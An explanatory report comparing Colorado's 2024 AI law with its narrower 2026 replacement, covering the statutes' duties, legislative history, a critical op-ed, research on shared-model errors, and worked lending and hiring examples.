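# Colorado's 2026 replacement of its AI law: the criticism and the defense

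## What Colorado repealed and what it enacted

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to enact a comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. In May 2026, before that law took effect, the state repealed it and replaced it with a narrower one. Both laws apply when a business or public body uses software to help decide whether a person gets a job, a loan, a home, a school place, insurance, medical care or public benefits. They differ in what they require of the companies involved.

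The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on race, age, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included impact, a system could fall under it even if no one intended harm. The replacement, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no such duty. It deals mostly with disclosure and applies to decisions that companies make on or after January 1, 2027.

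A lender might buy a software company's model that scores applicants on their income, debts and payment history, then refuse loans to anyone who scores below a cutoff. (This example assumes the lender is not a bank, because the 2024 law had a separate clause for banks.) The model might score reliable borrowers from certain mostly Black neighborhoods too low. The 2024 law would have required both companies to look for that kind of problem and try to reduce it. The 2026 law doesn't require either company to look for it, but the lender must disclose that it uses the model, and an applicant it turns down can ask for a person to reconsider. If the refusals amount to unlawful discrimination, the remedy comes from anti-discrimination laws that predate both statutes.

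### Whom and what the 2026 law covers

The 2026 law defines automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, as technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that is used in a decision about an individual. The lender's model qualifies. A consequential decision is one that relates to a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation in one of seven fields: education, employment, residential real estate in Colorado, financial and lending services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. A decision about price or other terms also counts if those terms are reasonably likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access. The definition excludes advertising, fraud prevention and routine administration.

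Most of the duties apply only to "covered ADMT", which is ADMT that a company uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The enacted text joins these two conditions with "and", though the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) paraphrases them with "or".

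The 2024 law had a lower threshold. It covered any AI system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning that it assisted in the decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". If a loan officer glanced at an AI score and then decided on the basis of pay stubs, the score could have changed the result, which would have been enough under the 2024 law. The 2026 test depends on whether it did. It is hard to tell from the text how much this narrows coverage, because the law lists scoring among the ways to affect an outcome. A lender that says its staff merely "consider" the score may still be covered. The attorney general may write rules on this point.

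In the example, the software company is the developer. The term covers a business that makes or sells covered ADMT, one that builds a component intended for such a system, and one that deliberately modifies a system so that it becomes covered. A component maker that does not know its product is part of covered ADMT is not a developer. The lender is the deployer, meaning a person or company doing business in Colorado that deploys covered ADMT.

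An adverse outcome entitles the individual to an explanation and a review. Adverse outcomes include denial of the loan and decisions that end, revoke or materially reduce someone's access. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), another law firm's analysis, emphasizes that worse terms can also qualify. If the lender offers one applicant 24 percent interest and similar applicants 14 percent, the outcome is adverse if the difference is likely to limit or effectively deny access to the loan. The 2024 law was broader on price, covering decisions with a significant effect on "the cost or terms" of a loan, whether or not the borrower could still afford to take it.

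### The duties compared

In *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes the change as a shift from a framework about algorithmic discrimination to one about transparency. The enacted texts support that description, though the new law keeps several of the old law's individual rights in altered form.

| Duty | 2024 law (never in force) | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
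| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers both owed it, for known or reasonably foreseeable risks | None; existing anti-discrimination law applies |
| Risk-management program | Deployer had to run one and update it regularly, with a recognized standard as the yardstick | None |
| Impact assessment | Deployer had to complete one for each system or comparable set of systems, repeat it every year, and repeat it within 90 days of a substantial modification | None |
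| Public statement | Developer and deployer each had to post a summary of their high-risk systems and how they managed discrimination risks | None |
| Notice before use | Deployer had to describe the system, its purpose and the nature of the decision, and mention any right to opt out of profiling | Deployer must disclose that it uses covered ADMT and explain how to get more information; a prominent posting or link is enough |
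| Explanation after a denial | "Principal reason or reasons", including how and how far the system contributed, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days: a plain-language account of the decision and the ADMT's role, a way to request details of the system and data, and an explanation of the person's rights |
| Data correction | Opportunity to correct any incorrect personal data that the system processed | On request, instructions for obtaining personal data and correcting errors; opinions, predictions and scores do not count |
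| Human review | Appeal, with human review "if technically feasible", unless an appeal was against the person's interest | On request, meaningful human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Developer documentation | Uses, training data, limitations, testing for discrimination, data governance and steps to reduce bias | Intended and harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations, instructions, and notice of material updates |
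| Record keeping | Deployer kept impact assessments and related records for three years after final use of the system | Developer and deployer keep records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years |

The top four rows contain most of what Colorado repealed. The lender would have had to write down what the scoring model was for, analyze whether it posed a risk of discrimination, record what it had done about that risk, and check every year that the model was not causing discrimination in use. If it discovered discrimination, it would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general. The software company would have had a parallel duty to report to the attorney general and to its customers. Colorado repealed all of this reporting, along with a separate rule that consumers must be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

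Applicants would have seen little of that work. The attorney general could demand an impact assessment, but the state's open-records law did not cover it, and the public got only the summary on the company's website. Many deployers with fewer than 50 employees did not have to run the program, complete the assessment or publish the summary. How much these duties helped a borrower therefore depended on whether they made lenders find and fix bad models before the borrower applied.

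The row on explanations matters most to someone a lender has already refused. The 2024 law entitled that person to "a statement disclosing the principal reason or reasons for the consequential decision". A lender might have had to write that the applicant's debts were too high for her income, that the scoring model's output largely determined the result, and that the data came from a particular credit bureau. The 2026 law requires a description of the decision and the ADMT's role in it. Read literally, it could allow a lender to write that it declined the application and that an automated score weighed heavily, without saying what lowered the score.

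The applicant can then ask for the name and version of the system, who developed it, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. The list does not include the factors behind the score. The statute mentions those factors in its definition of meaningful human review, which requires the lender's reviewer to have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". No provision expressly gives the applicant the same information.

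Loan applicants lose less from this change than job applicants or tenants do, because the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately entitles people to the reasons when a creditor turns them down. A creditor may use its federal notice to satisfy the Colorado law if the notice also meets the state's requirements.

Both laws let companies withhold trade secrets. The 2024 law required a deployer that did so to notify the consumer and give a basis for withholding the information; the 2026 law requires only the notification.

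The 2026 law sets a stricter standard for human review but may make it easier for companies to avoid providing it. The 2024 law did not define human review. The 2026 law requires a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, who considers the relevant primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". But the right to review now depends on commercial reasonableness rather than technical feasibility. A lender can nearly always have an employee reread a loan file, so the old condition would seldom have excused it from providing review. Whether rereading thousands of files is commercially reasonable depends on the cost, and the statute does not define the term.

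The right to correct data has a similar limit. If the lender's file wrongly shows a default, the applicant can have the error corrected. But she cannot demand that the lender correct the score the model computed from that data, and would have to ask the lender to reconsider the decision.

### Where the 2026 law reaches further

Commentators usually call the new law narrower. Its duties are narrower, but it covers a wider range of technology. The 2024 law applied to an "artificial intelligence system", defined as a machine-based system that "infers" from its inputs how to generate outputs. The definition of ADMT doesn't require inference, and any computation on personal data is enough. Suppose the lender replaces its model with a software scorecard that an employee wrote by hand, which adds forty points for a clean payment record and subtracts thirty for a recent move. The scorecard arguably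 infers nothing, so the 2024 law might not have covered it, but it appears to be ADMT because it is software that scores applicants.

Lawyers disagree about how much the new definition covers. Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as excluding a broad range of systems that lack machine learning. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) argues that the law now covers more kinds of technology and can include conventional scoring tools and rules-based systems. The law's text better supports Arnold & Porter's reading, because it excludes specific products, such as firewalls, calculators and databases, and only the exclusion for spreadsheets depends on the absence of machine learning.

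The difference could matter in government. In the *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025), the nonpartisan Colorado Legislative Council Staff recalled that the 2024 bill had not clearly applied to any existing state computer system, because most systems that decide benefits eligibility follow legal rules programmed by people. Agencies later disagreed about what the law covered. A rule-based benefits system processes personal data and computes a result, and the 2026 law lists eligibility and renewal determinations for public benefits among its subjects. If a state agency counts as a "person doing business in Colorado", the phrase that defines a deployer, such systems are much more likely to fall under the new law than the old one.

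In some respects, the 2026 law covers less than the 2024 law did. The 2024 law excluded tools such as calculators and databases only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The 2026 law excludes most of them outright. It also drops legal services from the covered fields and limits employment to work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which seems to leave out independent contractors.

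The new law protects more people in one respect. The 2024 law defined a consumer as a Colorado resident. The 2026 law adds anyone whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is decided by a person doing business there, so a Wyoming resident who applies to rent an apartment in Denver has the same rights as a local applicant.

The 2024 law had little on liability beyond a statement that it left other legal claims intact. Under the 2026 law, a developer or a deployer may be liable under state anti-discrimination law for a decision that covered ADMT materially influenced, with each bearing its share of the fault. A developer can be liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. A company cannot use a contract to shift the cost of its own discriminatory conduct onto the other party. If the software company in the example marketed its model for consumer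 loans, and a court found that the model had contributed to unlawful discrimination, the company could bear part of the fault. A clause making the lender pay that part would generally be void.

It is uncertain how much these provisions add. Morrison Foerster reads them as leaving the underlying legal standards unchanged, which would mean they govern who pays for discrimination but not what counts as discrimination. A person who sues still has to prove the case under existing law, and neither the 2024 nor the 2026 law creates a new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the duties in the table.

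### From signature to repeal

The 2024 law passed the House by 41 to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, but told lawmakers in a letter that he did so "with reservations", as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* quotes other passages of the letter, in which he objected to "a complex compliance regime" and urged the legislature to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, which was then scheduled for February 1, 2026.

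The legislature tried and failed to amend the 2024 law in 2025. On April 28, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the law's main sponsor, introduced a bill to amend it, *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (Colorado General Assembly, 2025). A week later, a Senate committee killed the bill by voting 5 to 2 to postpone it indefinitely. The National Law Review relayed reports that Rodriguez had ended the bill himself. The day after the vote, House Democrats tried to add a delay of the law to an unrelated bill, but they also failed.

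Polis then called a special session for August. The bill that passed there originally would have replaced the 2024 provisions with transparency rules for algorithmic systems. Lawmakers could not agree on that, so the final bill only moved the deadline to June 30, 2026. Polis signed it on August 28, 2025.

He also convened the Colorado AI Policy Work Group, made up of industry and consumer representatives, to negotiate a replacement. On March 17, 2026, he endorsed its draft, which had the group's unanimous support according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026). By late April, the AI company xAI had challenged the 2024 law in federal court.

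After two years of stalemate, the bill moved quickly. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it was introduced in the Senate on May 1, passed the Senate 34 to 1 on May 7 and passed the House 57 to 6 on May 9. The Senate accepted the House's amendments on May 12, again by 34 to 1, and Polis signed the bill on May 14. Rodriguez, again the main sponsor, said in The Colorado Sun (2026) that "everybody lost and everybody won" and that the consumer protections were less than he would have liked.

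Some provisions took effect immediately, including the instruction that the attorney general write rules on explanations after an adverse outcome and on correction and human review. Those rules are due by January 1, 2027, when the duties begin, and the attorney general's office released drafts for comment on August 11, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

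## The Westword op-ed and its comparison with the 2008 financial crisis

On June 7, 2026, less than four weeks after Governor Polis signed the 2026 law, the Denver newspaper Westword ran an opinion piece attacking it. The writer, Eduardo Samayoa, is an entrepreneur whose company, AI Clear, grades businesses on how openly they describe their use of AI. *Colorado just blinked on AI and we're going to pay for it* (Samayoa, 2026) argues that automated decisions are heading for a collapse like that of mortgage investments in 2008, and that Colorado has repealed the law meant to open those decisions to inspection.

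He makes two complaints that need separate evidence. The first is about what a person learns after a company turns her down, and the second is about the risk that companies across a whole market will make the same mistakes because they rely on the same few suppliers.

### The argument and its premises

Samayoa first compares the opacity of financial products before 2008 with that of the models that now help decide loans, insurance claims and job applications. Before the crisis, he writes, a handful of institutions packaged bad assets into products that nobody could see inside. (These were mostly bonds that paid investors from pools of home loans, many made to people who could not repay.) He says many institutions now cannot explain the models they use because they handed the thinking to vendors they have never audited.

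He then claims that the same vendors and model designs serve credit unions, lenders and insurers across the market, so when the models are wrong, "they will be wrong everywhere at once."

He also explains why he thinks nobody will catch the problem in time. A model that processes 10,000 loan applications while a person processes ten earns so much money, he writes, that asking hard questions looks like bad business. The 2024 statute would have countered this by making companies give the principal reasons for a decision. Its replacement, in his account, requires them to disclose that AI was involved, describe its role and offer an appeal. He concludes that Colorado is where the mortgage market was in 2006.

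The op-ed names no vendor, gives no market shares and describes no actual error, so most of these premises need support from elsewhere. Consumer Reports' *Mapping the Accountability Gap in AI-Powered Financial Services* supports two of them. It describes companies, including those that build AI, deploying it faster than they come to understand it, and a market that rewards speed and scale over validation.

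At least one Colorado lender also relies on an outside vendor. Credit Union of Colorado began using software from Scienaptic AI in October 2022 to underwrite car loans, credit cards, personal loans and lines of credit, according to an American Banker interview that the vendor reproduces. But the interview shows that lenders shared suppliers long before they bought AI. The credit union had previously relied on debt ratios and FICO scores, the standard US credit scores, and its head of lending said the credit bureau report was "the primary driver". The new model adds rent payments and bank-account data, which could make the credit union's mistakes less like its competitors', at least until those competitors buy the same model.

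### AI Clear's grades

Samayoa's main evidence comes from his own company, AI Clear. He writes that it found no company in any of seven regulated fields scoring above a B, and that companies in the fields with the most important decisions disclose the least. He says in the piece that he built the service, but does not mention what it sells.

He explained the method in Chowdhry's *AI Clear*, an interview on the business site Pulse 2.0. The company's public registry grades more than 500 companies from A+ to F on a five-part rubric. The rubric draws on two guides to managing AI risk, one from the US standards agency NIST and one from the International Organization for Standardization. Staff scored the first companies by hand. The company then built software to collect and score public evidence, and at the time of the interview it was still checking by hand whether a sample of the automated grades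 matched expert judgment. The finding about B grades therefore probably rests partly on scores that nobody had yet verified.

Even if the grades are accurate, they measure only disclosure. A lender that published a detailed web page about a model that is inaccurate for renters would get a better grade than one that tested its model for bias every month but published nothing. The absence of A grades is some evidence for Samayoa's first premise, that outsiders can't see into these systems, but it isn't evidence about how often the systems err or whether they come from the same vendors.

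It is also unclear how surprising the result is. The 2024 law would have required public statements about high-risk systems, but it never took effect, so companies had little legal reason to publish them. (Samayoa wrongly told Chowdhry that he built AI Clear while that law "was in force".) The company plans to test its grades by checking whether businesses that faced AI-related enforcement between 2022 and 2025 score below a B. That test will need a comparison group, because if nearly every company scores below a B, the enforcement targets will too.

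AI Clear sells certification audits starting at $15,000 and charges institutions roughly $25,000 to more than $200,000 a year to monitor the companies they deal with. Companies do not pay for their grades, and Samayoa says an internal firewall separates grading from certification. He also told Chowdhry that he gains potential buyers as more states pass disclosure laws, which gives him a commercial interest in the policy he recommends. He named the credit-rating agency Moody's as a model for the business. Moody's was one of the agencies that gave top grades to mortgage bonds before the crash, a failure the op-ed mentions: "The ratings said buy." Unlike the companies AI Clear grades, the sellers of those bonds paid for their grades.

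Samayoa writes that he looked for an independent transparency framework before founding the company and found nothing. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores the developers of large general-purpose models, had existed since 2023. In its third edition, 13 companies averaged 41, down 17 points from the previous edition, though IBM scored 95. A borrower could not have learned anything about her lender from the index, so Samayoa did find a gap, but a smaller one than he describes.

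### The legal claims

Samayoa accurately says that the 2024 law called for the principal reasons behind a decision. He then says that companies under the 2026 law need not reveal "the actual model logic", which he thinks would help people challenge a decision in court. The 2024 law did not require companies to reveal model logic either, though a reader could easily conclude from his account that it did.

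For the lender in the earlier example, the model's logic would be how it weighs debts against payment history to produce a score. The law the Colorado General Assembly passed in 2024 required lenders to disclose only the principal reasons for a decision, how the system contributed to it, and the data behind it. A refused applicant might have learned that her debts were too high for her income, but not how many points each debt took off her score.

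The earlier law's clause on how the system contributed to a decision came closest to covering model logic, and much of that clause survives. The 2026 law requires a description of the technology's role, which FPF reads as including the extent of its contribution. Colorado dropped the express right to the reasons for a decision. Those reasons would have been useful even without any model logic, since an applicant whose letter mentions a default she never had knows at once what to dispute.

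Federal credit law reduces this loss in the op-ed's first example, a loan. The American Fintech Council, a trade group, has asked Colorado to base its own disclosures on the federal notice. Samayoa's complaint is stronger for a job applicant.

His reference to court also needs correcting, because neither law lets a person sue a company for violating it. Both left existing claims, such as discrimination claims, in place, and the 2026 law adds that complying with it is not a defense against them.

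The 2024 law could still have helped a refused applicant indirectly. If the lender had written that her debts were too high but her file showed low debts, her lawyer could have used the mismatch as evidence that the stated reason was false. Under the 2026 law, she may have to sue before she can demand the reasons as evidence.

How much protection the repeal removed also depends on which institution made the decision. The op-ed mentions credit unions and insurers. The 2024 law treated a bank or credit union as compliant if its regulator examined it under rules at least as strict as the law's own, including regular audits for discrimination, and it had a separate exemption for insurers. Some of the institutions Samayoa worries about might therefore never have had to follow the duties he wants restored.

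He is mostly wrong about records. "Unlike 2008," he writes, "there won't even be a paper trail of what was inside." From 2027, the new law requires both the vendor and the lender to keep records for at least three years. The vendor's records must include version numbers, change logs and the update notices it sent to customers. The lender must keep whatever is reasonably necessary to show that it complied, which may include the same kinds of record. If wrongful refusals jumped one March, an investigator could probably work out which lenders were running which version of the model that month.

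She might not be able to find out why the version failed. The 2026 law does not expressly require anyone to save the old model so that an expert could rerun an application, or to record how accurate the model was. Under the 2024 law, the lender's impact assessments would have included any metrics it used to judge performance, and the lender would have kept the assessments for three years after it stopped using the system. Under the 2026 law, the three years for the vendor's records start when it creates each record. It could discard a log from January 2027 in January 2030, even if lenders were still using the version the log describes, unless another law required it to keep the log longer.

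### How shared models produce shared errors

The prediction that models will be "wrong everywhere at once" depends on how closely the lenders' mistakes match. Suppose 1,000 people who would repay a loan each apply to the same ten lenders, and every lender's model wrongly rejects 10 percent of such people. The lenders could all use one vendor's model, or they could use ten models whose errors are unrelated.

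| | One shared model | Ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals in total | 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| People refused at least once | 100 | About 650 |
| People refused by all ten lenders | 100 | Almost certainly none |
| People refused by all ten after a bad update raises one model's error rate to 30 percent | 300 | Almost certainly none |

The models are equally accurate. With independent models, most applicants are wrongly refused by at least one lender, but the chance that all ten refuse the same person is one in ten billion (0.1 multiplied by itself ten times). With a shared model, 100 people cannot get a loan anywhere. A faulty update to the shared model then locks out 200 more in a day. With independent models, the same update affects only one lender, and its applicants can still try the other nine.

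Real markets fall between the two columns. If half of each model's errors came from a flaw common to all ten, such as a data source that misreports rent payments, every lender would reject the same 50 or so people, even though the lenders had bought from ten vendors.

Researchers call the first column algorithmic monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop and can lose all of it to one pest. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalized the idea in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). They found that when firms share an algorithm, the average quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own judgment case by case and there is no sudden failure. A good candidate whom the algorithm underrates never gets a second opinion. They set out the conditions under which average quality can fall, but did not find that it always does.

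In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues worried that shared algorithms would produce "outcome homogenization", in which the same people get the same bad result everywhere. They also studied whether models with common components give similar outputs. If they do, buying from different vendors offers less protection than it seems to.

Later work on language models suggests that this worry was justified. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. In one set of 71 models the rate was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. In another set of 349 models it was 42 percent, compared with about 13 percent for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when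 they came from different companies and had different designs. If that pattern holds, the market will become more uniform as the products improve.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked one of the language models at random, about 20 percent got no interview. Some of those people were presumably poor matches whom good models should all reject, so the 20 percent figure reflects both shared errors and shared good judgment.

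Two papers report that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a legal question picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Taking a majority vote is therefore a poor safeguard when models make the same mistakes.

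None of these studies tested the models that score borrowers, which usually learn from repayment records and do not answer questions in words. The scoring models' errors may be more or less similar than chatbots' errors. The research makes Samayoa's premise plausible, but nobody has published a comparison of Colorado lenders' models that would confirm it.

Researchers also disagree about how much harm monoculture does. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan argue that critics have overstated it. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing changes who those ten are. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by the next firm using the same algorithm, because the first has already taken its favorite out of the pool. *Price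 of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds that the loss in overall welfare has an upper limit in its own model of a hiring market, and concludes that the risk does not look grave.

Hedden and Raghavan allow an exception for markets where every firm accepts anyone who scores above a fixed cutoff. In those markets, more people get accepted when the algorithms differ. They set this case aside for hiring because it would require extra jobs. It fits lending better, since a lender can approve everyone who clears its cutoff as long as it has money to lend. Most of the 100 people locked out in the table would therefore have got loans in the other market.

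The op-ed treats loans, jobs and insurance claims as one problem, but the research suggests that a model shared by many companies affects each differently. In lending, it can reduce the number of creditworthy people who get loans. In hiring, it may mostly change who gets the jobs. Someone with an insurance claim can take it only to her own insurer, so she gains little if other insurers use different software. The danger in insurance is that one fault affects the customers of many insurers in the same week.

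Hedden and Raghavan write that monoculture also has an advantage, because discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome traces back to one algorithm. Repairing a fault in the shared model fixes it for all ten lenders. This helps only if somebody looks for the fault, and Samayoa's point about profits is that nobody will.

### How far the comparison with 2008 holds

The comparison works best for risks that firms or investors share without knowing it. Before 2008, investors who thought they had spread their risk held bonds exposed to the same fall in house prices. A lender today may not know that its competitors rely on the same vendor, or that two vendors buy the same data.

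But the mistakes in 2008 were the opposite of those the op-ed describes. Lenders approved people who couldn't repay, and investors paid too much for the resulting bonds. Samayoa writes mainly about people whom a model wrongly turns away. A wrongful refusal can seriously harm the applicant, but the lender loses only the interest it would have earned.

Borrowing caused much of the damage in 2008. An investment bank that buys $100 of bonds with $97 of borrowed money and $3 of its own is insolvent once the bonds lose more than 3 percent of their value, and several large firms had borrowed in roughly that proportion. Their losses spread because a failing bank could not repay the banks that had lent to it, and firms that sold bonds quickly pushed down prices for everyone who still held them. Because nobody knew who was holding the losses, banks became afraid to lend to each other.

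When ten lenders wrongly refuse the same applicant, the refusals have a common cause and do not spread from lender to lender in this way. Once the vendor corrects the model, the error stops affecting new applicants.

A shared model that underestimates risk would be a closer parallel to 2008. Suppose the vendor trained its model on data from good years, and it predicts that 2 percent of borrowers will default when the true figure is 8 percent. All ten lenders would then take unexpected losses at about the same time. If they had borrowed heavily, or had sold the loans to investors who had, a similar crisis could begin. Samayoa's warning about correlated risk spreading through the system fits this case better than the cases he describes. Judging how likely it is would require knowing how much lending depends on each vendor, and he gives no figures.

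Financial regulators take a version of this risk seriously. In a November 2024 report on AI, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, listed dependence on a few suppliers as a vulnerability. It also warned that common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing decisions move together. In October 2025 it published a report on how authorities could monitor the problem. Much of the board's concern was with suppliers of chips, cloud computing and pretrained models, which are a level below the op-ed's vendors in the supply chain.

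### What the two laws did about shared vendors

Neither Colorado law dealt with concentration directly. They had no provisions on how many lenders use a given model, no limit on a vendor's market share and no requirement that companies have a second supplier. Scholars have proposed stronger measures. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whose 2022 paper Hedden and Raghavan criticize, raised the possibility of making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. Creel has also suggested that firms add some randomness to their decisions, so that the same people are not always rejected.

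Under the 2024 law, if one of the ten lenders gave the vendor a credible report that its model had caused discrimination, the vendor would have had 90 days to warn the attorney general and every other customer it knew of. The same duty applied if the vendor discovered the problem in its own tests. The duty covered only discrimination, so it would not have applied to a model that wrongly refused people for reasons unrelated to race, age or another protected trait.

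The 2026 law instead requires a vendor to notify each customer of material updates and of changes to the model's limitations, whether or not they involve discrimination. The duty is weaker in other respects, because the vendor has "a reasonable time" to give notice, need not tell the attorney general, and is not required to test for problems.

The 2026 law does more about shared vendors than the 2024 law did in one respect. It adds a right to ask for a system's name, version and developer, whereas the 2024 law required only a plain-language description of the system. An applicant refused by four lenders could therefore write to all four and, if the vendors have supplied those details, find out whether the lenders used the same model.

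## The charge that the law only gives notice

The 2026 law's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, made much the same complaint a month before Samayoa's op-ed. He told a Senate committee on May 5 that the bill was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements" and that "it just tells you an (automated) decision's been made" (Woodruff, 2026, *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, Colorado Newsline).

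Rodriguez was defending one of the bill's stricter provisions at the time. The work group's draft had given companies up to 90 days to fix a violation before the state could act, which he called a "get-out-of-jail-free card". His bill cut this period to 60 days and ended it in 2030. He argued that by then companies should be able to manage something as simple as a disclosure, so he had a reason to make the requirements sound minor. But he also said he was "not happy" that the bill was less comprehensive than the 2024 law, and blamed the technology industry's spending.

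News reports described the bill in similar terms. The Colorado Sun reported that companies would "just have to notify consumers when the technology is being used", though its next sentence said they would also have to offer an appeal. *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law*, on the website of the public radio station KUNC, is the same article, so it adds no independent support. Axios' *Colorado lawmakers send new AI bill to the governor* said companies would no longer have to explain how their systems work and called the new approach "disclosure-focused".

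Advocates focused on what the legislature had removed. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), a statement by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), lists the lost testing and safety duties and describes what remains after an adverse decision as "limited rights". *AI bill heads to governor with bipartisan backing*, an article on the Colorado business-news site The Sum & Substance, quotes Dennis Dougherty, head of the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions. He told a House committee that the bill was not something that "protects Colorado workers properly from harms". Representative Javier Mabrey, a Denver Democrat, said the bill did "nowhere near enough", but voted for it because he thought some regulation was better than none.

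"Notice-only" is a summary of the criticism, and none of the critics used the phrase. None said that the law protects nobody, and most acknowledged that it gives people some rights beyond notice. The dispute is over how much those rights help someone who needs them.

### A rejected job applicant under each law

Suppose a Denver freight company with 200 employees advertises for a dispatcher and gets 400 applications. A screening tool licensed from a software vendor ranks the applicants by their résumés, and a recruiter reads the top 40. One woman ranks 312th, and the company rejects her without anyone there reading her résumé.

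The tool misread a date and recorded that her last job ended in 2021, when it ended in 2025. It also takes off points for any gap in employment, and she has a real 14-month gap from an earlier illness. The misread date affects only her, while the penalty for gaps affects everyone with a similar history and may lower the scores of disabled applicants as a group.

Under the 2024 law, the company would have had to assess the tool for discrimination before she applied and review it every year. The vendor would have had to tell the company how it had tested the tool. A careful assessment might have caught the penalty for gaps, but the applicant would probably never have seen the assessment.

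The company would also have had to tell her before the decision that it used the tool, what the tool was for and how to contact the company. After rejecting her, it would have had to give its principal reasons. The letter might have said that the tool ranked her too low for a recruiter to read her résumé, mainly because it found no employment since 2021. She would have seen the mistake and could have corrected the date and, if human review was technically feasible, appealed to a person. The law as passed in 2024 set no deadline for the letter or the appeal.

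Without the attorney general's rules, the 2026 law first requires a more modest notice. The company could meet this requirement with a link beside the "apply" button that tells her it uses automated technology in hiring and how she can learn more. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the company must describe the decision and the tool's role in it, and explain her rights. Many employers never reply to people they turn down, so the deadline is an improvement. But the letter could say only that the company did not select her and that an automated ranking determined which résumés its recruiter read, without mentioning 2021.

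She would have to find the mistake herself. If she asks what data the tool used, the company could answer "employment history, from your résumé", which is accurate but doesn't help her. She can also ask how to get and correct her personal data. If the company then shows her the record the tool made from her résumé, she will find the wrong date.

The right to correct data extends to job applicants. Colorado's general privacy act largely excludes workplace decisions, as the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins points out. The 2026 law sets aside the act's exclusion of job applicants when they ask for a correction, but does not expressly do so when they ask to see their data. An employer could therefore argue that applicants may correct their data but have no right to see it first. That reading would make the instructions for requesting data almost useless to applicants, so a court might well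 reject it.

She could skip these steps and ask for human review. A reviewer who read her résumé, the primary evidence in her case, would see that she worked until 2025, and could also decide that an old illness has no bearing on whether she can dispatch trucks. Human review could therefore deal with both problems, so it is the most valuable thing the law offers her and the main reason that Rodriguez's description is inaccurate.

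### What stands between her and a second look

The company owes her the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* says this condition could limit the burden on employers. Suppose a proper review takes 20 minutes. If 30 of the 360 people whose résumés nobody read ask for one, the work takes ten hours. If all 360 ask, it takes 120 hours, or three weeks of one employee's time for a single vacancy, and the company would probably call that unreasonable. The statute does not specify how many reviews the company would still have to do, or for whom.

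The law also does not set a deadline for the review or require the company to keep the job open. This matters more in hiring than in lending. A lender that reverses a February denial in March can still make the loan, but by the time a reviewer agrees that the tool was wrong about the applicant, the freight company may have hired someone else.

Correcting the date might not be enough, since the company would not have to correct the ranking based on the wrong one. If the company chose to run the tool again with the right date, the tool would still take off points for her illness. She might rise only from 312th to 90th, and the recruiter would still not read her résumé.

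Trade secrets could hinder the reviewer as well as the applicant. The reviewer must know about the principal factors behind the ranking, but that information need not include trade secrets. A vendor might claim that the way its tool treats employment gaps is a trade secret. The reviewer could still read the résumé, but might not realize why the tool had ranked it so low.

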